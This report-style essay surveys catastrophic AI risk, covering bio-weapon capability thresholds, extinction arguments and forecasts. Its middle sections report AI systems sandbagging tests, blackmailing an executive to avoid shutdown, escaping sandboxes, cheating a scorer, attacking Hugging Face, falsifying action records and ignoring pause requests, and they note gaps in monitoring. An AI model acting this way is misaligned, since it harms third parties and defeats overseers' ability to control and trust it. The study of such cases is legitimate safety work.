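AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of these thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds, while Google DeepMind has one, for help to people with low to medium resources. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

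| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Treated as reached, as a precaution | "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering process without people. Not treated as reached |
| Anthropic | "CB-1": significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Treated as reached, provisionally | "CB-2": significant help towards weapons with potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Judged not reached by Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 |

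OpenAI first applied the High rating in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent. It gave GPT-5 the same rating the following month, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. The rating therefore means OpenAI could not rule out the danger, so it is consistent with a laboratory trial that found no significant uplift. OpenAI also compares its models with the tools available in 2021, whereas the trial compared LLMs with the internet of 2025.

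Anthropic has treated its leading models as past the CB-1 threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In 2026 it did the same for Opus 4.7 but judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It had little confidence in the wording of either threshold. It found it hard to say whether a model passes CB-1, and it conceded that many models already give significant help if CB-2 is read very literally, though it thought such a reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. A company that writes and interprets its own threshold can reword it as models approach it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has corrected a poor definition or relaxed a limit.

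Outsiders checked some of the evidence, but the companies made the final judgements. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week with the biological content filter off, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They found that it usually withheld practical details, which probably limits how much it helps novices, but they worried that its high-level reasoning could help experts. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, run a laboratory trial, or rule on whether the model's High rating was justified.

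In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab may become a more permanent checker of AI models, since one of its two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so the companies whose models it would examine may provide most of its funds.

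### Known agents, novel agents and extinction

The evidence is best for known agents, but it covers only part of the work of making a weapon. Models answer hard practical questions better than most virologists, and they help novices with problems on a computer. In the laboratory, the models of mid-2025 probably gave modest help with single tasks. No public experiment has followed anyone through producing and releasing a weapon. Anterola and colleagues note that most tests concentrate on the early stages, where information is the main barrier, and that there are no agreed tests for the later physical stages. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical limit for biological risk.

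No comparable trial has been done for novel agents, where skilled people matter most. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm or show that anyone would use such capability to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company also said that its newer models, unlike its older ones, could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. This is the developer's judgement, and no published comparison of scientists working with and without the model supports it.

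Specialised biological design models raise a separate concern because they can be used to design the biological agent itself, not just to advise a person. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used them to design 16 working phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. This shows that AI can help experts create new, functioning viruses. Making one that is more dangerous to people than anything in nature is a different and harder problem.

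None of these experiments tests whether AI helps people make a weapon that could kill everyone. Such a weapon would need a combination of traits that no known pathogen has. Even CB-2 is far below that level, since a disease could do many times the damage of COVID-19 and still leave most people alive. Researchers could not safely run a direct trial, because a participant who succeeded would have made the weapon.

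## Observed cases of AI systems acting against instructions

AI could also become dangerous without a human attacker, by acting against the instructions of the people who run it. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025, described three conditions that could together cause a loss of control: a system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment gives it the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

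Laboratory tests mainly provide evidence about the first condition, because researchers choose the environment and limit what the system can do. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about all three conditions.

### Deception in laboratory tests

Researchers infer a model's aims from its actions and from its chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a task. That text is useful evidence, but it may leave out the factors that determine the model's choices.

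In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated situations to measure how often models acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In one, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately gave wrong answers on a chemistry test after a document indicated that a model that did too well would not be released. Across the evaluations, o3 acted covertly 13% of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7%. After the team trained both models to consult written rules against deception before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

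That improvement is hard to interpret because the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside a test.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at invented companies (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs. When it was explicitly instructed against such behaviour, it did so in 37 of 100. In another version, the model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

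Critics object that researchers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Here the emails gave the model both a motive and a means for blackmail, and left it few harmless options. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares such research to 1970s studies that claimed apes had learned language. Those studies relied heavily on striking anecdotes and had weak controls. The Anthropic team said it knew of no such blackmail in real use.

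According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the UN panel nevertheless found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and that scientists could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions. The objection that tests are contrived applies less to the breach that became public the same month, because nobody had set out to provoke it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

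In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was an internal research model it did not plan to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used any other route.

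OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Between 7 and 13 July it ran tens of thousands of agents, some for several days.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help on an internal system that other agents could read. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. About 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked on the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued roughly a tenth of all assignments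 while it was active.

Agents also gained access to the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, without a human directing the individual steps, and roughly 95% of them ran on the internal research model. OpenAI reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

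### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

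Within hours the agents found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI had never switched on the automated check of how the agents obtained each flag. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the check would run, so they spent days trying to fool it.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI emphasized the search for answers more, but it also found that reasoning about the scorer led agents to continue even when they already had the correct flags. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test by cheating. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for completing a task in an unintended way that still earns a high score.

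The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A small minority refused to take part and called the hacking unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used the board.

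Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. In a summary of the review, Greenblatt (2026) described all the falsifications the reviewers saw as easy-to-notice tests, and said that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automated scorer. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

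The review has important limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught no deliberate lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

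### Missed warnings

The behaviour began two months before the attack, in tasks that were not hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal system to get online. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing scientific file. By late May a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and gaining internet access without permission.

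On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal system, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the messages.

The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Other agents then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI began stopping the runs only after an alert on 19 July. Willison (2026) reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials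 and found that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI had developed software that checks models' chains of thought for dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on the July tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. An alert might not have been enough, though, because staff who received one in June let the run continue.

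### Changes and training pauses

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also restricted access to the internal model, and is training models to report broken tasks or stop safely and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

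The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI announced a much broader pause in September, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions, but the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The September incident suggests that the August changes had not solved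 the problem, although OpenAI caught the agent and stopped the affected run.

### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic was also affected, as well as OpenAI. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

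The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in a full simulation, with the hacking filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models cannot establish a trend, but the result counts against the hope that such behaviour will disappear as models improve.

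In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November it disclosed another, described in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of a safety measure, training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

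### Loss of control or a badly run test?

The UN panel treats the breach as a warning about how companies train agents. Its brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Greater skill usually reduces mistakes, but it can make a system with a bad aim more effective at pursuing it. The panel also blames neglect of basic cybersecurity. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

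Others interpret the incident more narrowly. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had also asked the models to hack and removed safeguards present in the models its customers use. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

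A third group objects to talk of "rogue" agents. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that it distracts from the decisions of the company that designed and ran the tests. They worry that it could weaken the investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

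The test conditions explain much of the damage but not all of the behaviour. The spreadsheet agent in May had no hacking assignment. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. The panel is therefore probably right that all three conditions were present, although "not a laboratory" is only half true, since the agents came from a laboratory test even though the victims' computers were real. Misalignment does not excuse OpenAI, because it chose the training, the safeguards and whether to stop the run in June.

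Whether this was a loss of control depends on how much weight one gives to stopping the agents. For days nobody directed or constrained them, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the episode as a significant loss of control. But OpenAI began ending the runs on the day of the July alert. Until then, the main failure was a failure to notice the danger and act on it.

### How far this is from a threat to everyone

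The July agents were pursuing a high score, which did not require them to hurt anyone. The limits on what they could do are better evidence that they posed no threat of extinction, because the argument for that threat from misalignment is about what a far more capable system might do in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

The agents worked mostly on OpenAI's computers and within budgets OpenAI had set. They interfered with each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They did not need one, but they never discovered this. To threaten everyone, agents would have to keep operating after people had found them and tried to shut them down worldwide. They would also need a physical means of killing people almost everywhere, which the breach did not provide.

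Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet using a lasting network of hijacked computers. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Agents that survived on other people's machines would escape one of the main limits on the July swarm, but economic damage on that scale would still be very far from extinction.

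METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances. Researchers could investigate that safely only in a simulation, and a model that detected the simulation might behave better than it would outside it.

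## Arguments and scenarios for extinction caused by AI

No AI system has tried to kill everyone, so the argument that one might succeed concerns systems that do not exist yet. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds most such claims vague because their proponents rarely explain step by step how today's systems could lead to a threat to humanity. Carlsmith (2021) was more explicit than most in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument about loss of control into six premises and gives each a probability. A RAND team later started from extinction itself and looked for a physical way it could happen.

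### Carlsmith's six premises

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference. A capable AI system with a goal its developers did not intend might therefore try to gain power over people and keep it, without being hostile to them. Carlsmith points out that such a system could plan against the people trying to contain it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is only hard to clean up.

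Some writers compare humans facing advanced AI to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer how they build AI.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would allow them to do. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns, which are not Carlsmith's, show his first five figures lowered or raised by ten percentage points.

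| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
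| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new figures for the separate premises.

### Would anyone build such systems?

Carlsmith's 65% estimate for feasibility came mainly from his own forecast of AI progress. In July 2025 Brookings published a more sceptical article, citing a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Carlsmith's premise requires less than general intelligence, since a system need only excel at some tasks that bring power. The Brookings article also found no evidence that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an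 ordinary technician. That objection is now much weaker, because about a year later METR's investigators were relying on a model to analyse the transcripts of the Hugging Face breach.

The article also raises an objection that does not depend on the pace of progress: AI systems are tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, and any purposes they seem to have come from their developers. It then explains that this is little comfort, because a system can pursue the wrong task without having free will. For example, developers once trained an agent to collect points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win races, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead.

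Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that companies might not need planning systems, because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the same work. This objection seems weaker than it did in 2021, now that AI companies build and sell agents. Treating the first two premises as certain, without changing the probabilities of the other four, raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%.

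### Would they seek power?

Carlsmith gave the premise about alignment a probability of only 40%, partly because a system can have flawed goals and still never seek power in any situation it meets. He does expect developers to struggle to give systems the right goals, since they reward behaviour they can measure and neither choose nor fully understand the goals a system learns. A system with flawed goals might also behave well in tests because good behaviour gets it released.

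*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition for the argument. Some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Models' reasoning already includes remarks that they may be in a test. However, a system would have reason to pretend only if it cared about what happens after its release, and it would have to escape detection by people looking for such pretence. Carlsmith also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking may remove much of it.

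His threshold of $1 trillion in damage is about six times the damage caused by Hurricane Katrina. He thought developers would have strong reasons to prevent failures on that scale, but that some would be careless and competition would push others to follow.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In 2025 they argued that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, and that organisations will take decades to adopt it fully. They think few organisations would let a system make important decisions before it had proved reliable at less important ones, so a badly misaligned system would fail long before it had much power. They put more trust in limited permissions, monitoring and human oversight than in attempts to perfect a system's goals.

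The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people had adopted chatbots at work very quickly, often without waiting for their employers. It also doubted that ordinary controls would work on systems more capable than the people supervising them.

The July breach partly supports both sides. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which shows that a system can do harm before any customer decides whether to trust it. But OpenAI had not run its monitoring software, and a missing precaution is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Monitoring might not work against a much better hacker, however.

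### Could people stop them?

An AI system that seeks power may not get it. It might need money, computers, laboratories and human helpers, and large projects are hard to hide. Other AI systems might help defend the networks it tried to enter. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures, and that each would lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Countries have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power.

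Attempts to correct AI systems could fail if the systems hid their aims until long after release, if safer systems cost more and lost customers, or if capabilities improved faster than governments and companies could respond. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The time left to correct them depends on how quickly they acquire those abilities.

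Some researchers expect that to happen very quickly once AI can do AI research, because each system would help build a better one. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against expecting such rapid and sustained improvement. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 2010s the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of its chips every two years. Another is that research also needs experiments, factories and electricity, and the slowest of these can hold back everything else.

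In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. In early 2025, the computing power used in developers' largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three, and improvements made after the main training contributed perhaps another factor of three.

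AI's contribution to research could have little effect at first and then a sudden one. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year, growing by 4% annually, and AI does one unit, growing tenfold annually. The total rises from 101 units to 114 after one year, 208 after two and more than 1,100 after three.

This is growth in effort, but Thorstad's objection concerns results. If each advance took ten times as much work as the last, tenfold growth in effort would yield advances at a steady rate, with no explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields dependent on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. The remaining disagreement is about how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast effort grows. The figures for effort are also uncertain, and the 90% range for recent growth in training runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

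Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion, but one would make problems harder to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier decision.

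### How much weight the 5% can bear

Moving five of the probabilities down or up by ten percentage points each changes the result to anywhere from 1.8% to 12%, and few people can claim to know the probability of any premise that precisely. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

The premises may also depend on one another more than a reader notices. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the premises on alignment, large-scale power-seeking and disempowerment have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it is easy, they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages equal Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%. But the chance that all three premises are true is about 22%, compared with 10% from multiplying the averages, and this raises the final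 result from 5% to 11%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith tried to estimate them this way, but warned that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. The number of premises can also bias the answer. People hesitate to call any step almost certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was used to thinking about the original six.

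He expected errors in both directions. His figure could be too low because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, or too high because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The 5% is best read as a summary of one careful person's judgements. It is mainly useful because people who disagree can say which premise they reject.

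### From losing power to dying out

Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity permanently losing power, which is not the same as extinction. Some people dispute even his 95% probability that this would be a catastrophe, because they expect very intelligent systems to discover good values for themselves. He doubts this, since making a program built to lose at chess more intelligent would not change its goal to winning.

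Extinction would also require the systems in control to kill everyone or let everyone die. Carlsmith gives no probability for this. If it were 50%, his 5.1% estimate would imply about a 2.6% chance of extinction. He thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully, for instance by selling useful services. It might harm people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, or it might neglect the food, water and climate people need.

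*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats extinction as a separate claim. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention would fail and why survivors could not recover, and evidence for one step does not establish the rest.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published a study that focused on this last part of the argument. Vermeer's team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

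The team considered three ways in which AI might contribute to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI system might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. None of these scenarios led to extinction. Even if a system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everywhere people live or to contaminate all farmland. Vermeer added that attacks on the most flammable areas would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which agrees with the published climate models.

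RAND's team was less sure about pathogens. It could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). An AI system would need human helpers or versatile robots to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The workers who maintained its power supply and computers would also be dying. RAND thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down, so a system that killed people quickly might disable itself before it killed everyone.

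Ordinary global warming did not meet the test either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

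This is the only one of the three methods from which isolation would not protect people, since the whole planet would heat up. It is also probably the hardest to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant. Releasing 200 million tonnes of gas over 20 years would mean ten million tonnes a year, more than 700 times as much. Governments would probably have years to find and close the factories, unless the AI had already made that impossible.

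From these scenarios the team derived four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from them
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thought that a system without all four capabilities would fail. He called each scenario immensely challenging and said none could happen by accident. But he thought someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. RAND also noted that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single method had to reach everybody.

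Vermeer opposed halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He preferred measures that would also help against other causes of extinction, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied that RAND should have studied how an AI system might take control, rather than how it might kill everyone. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone they want to rule. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system might also take control by killing relatively few people, or by manipulating what people believe and paying them to help. Once its control was secure, it would have unlimited time to cause extinction.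 The Observatory also saw no reason why a system more intelligent than RAND's researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had examined.

The point about time is sound, because isolated survivors are much less of an obstacle if they can never rebuild or resist. RAND's results are informative about a sudden attack on a world that is still fighting back, but they provide little evidence about a world that AI has already defeated.

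The Rotterdam comparison is weaker because a German army was already in the Netherlands, ready to occupy it. Even so, the Dutch government went into exile and its colonies fought on. An AI system would need soldiers, police or robots in nearly every country. As long as it relied on people to run power stations and chip factories, it would also have a reason to keep many of them alive. RAND's requirement that the system survive without human maintainers therefore also applies to the slow route, although the system would have longer to meet it.

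RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is more doubtful for the slow route to extinction. People have driven many species extinct unintentionally by taking over their habitat. An AI system with lasting control might do the same to people while pursuing another goal. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an AI needs neither consciousness nor hostility to cause a catastrophe, since a badly specified objective can be enough.

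The disagreement is therefore largely about Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking would grow until humanity had permanently lost power, to which he gave a probability of 40%. The Observatory argues that taking control is much easier than killing everyone. This is surely right, but it doesn't show that taking control is easy enough to be likely.

### Losing control gradually

Humanity might also lose control even if no AI system seeks power. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and people make most of what other people read and watch. If AI took over these roles, states and companies would have less reason to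 consider what people want.

Each step could look sensible, because a company that replaced its managers with AI might outcompete one that didn't, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might have more money to spend. But governments that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens than those that depend on taxes, and something similar could happen with revenue from AI. The changes could also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence the laws meant to protect workers.

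Losing control to AI can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. People who could never again change how their world was run might have lost most of humanity's potential, even if they were healthy and well fed. Sienicki and Sienicki add the condition that people must also have lost any realistic way to regain their influence. Under that condition, delegating decisions to AI would not count as an existential catastrophe if voters could still take those decisions back.

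That condition is the most obvious weakness in the argument. People might keep their votes and own the AI systems, and they could use obedient AI to notice the problem and organise against it. Kulveit and his colleagues think competition and the declining value of human work would gradually weaken those defences. They may be right, but the process has barely begun, and it is a strong claim that its effects would be permanent. A society that regretted its choices could have decades to reverse them.

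Carlsmith's 5% estimate does not cover this route, because each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. Extinction would again need a separate argument, perhaps that an economy run by and for machines eventually took the land and energy people need to live. Governments might also have no single event to detect. Regulators can look for a dangerous model or a secret factory, but on this route every decision might be legal and even popular.

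## Expert surveys and forecasts of extinction

Most published probabilities of human extinction come from people who weighed the evidence they knew and settled on a number. No climate model, epidemic model or laboratory trial gives one. Toby Ord's estimates are among the best known. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. AI accounted for most of that, at one in ten, while he put engineered pandemics at one in 30 and nuclear war at one in 1,000. He meant these numbers to show only the right order of magnitude.

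Other philosophers have given very different totals. William MacAskill put the risk of existential catastrophe in the twenty-first century at 1%. In 1996 John Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at at least 30%, or about 7% a century at a constant rate.

### The published figures

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament collected forecasts from specialists in each danger and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The table lists their median forecasts alongside the philosophers' estimates and the results of the 2008 survey at the Oxford conference.

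| Cause | Who answered | Year | Outcome | Horizon | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Leslie | 1996 | Extinction | Five centuries | 30% or more |
| All causes | Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 19% |
| All causes | MacAskill | About 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 1% |
| All causes | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 17% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 1% |
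| All causes | Domain experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 6% |
| Nuclear war | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.074% |
| Nuclear war | Domain experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3.3% |
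| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.01% |
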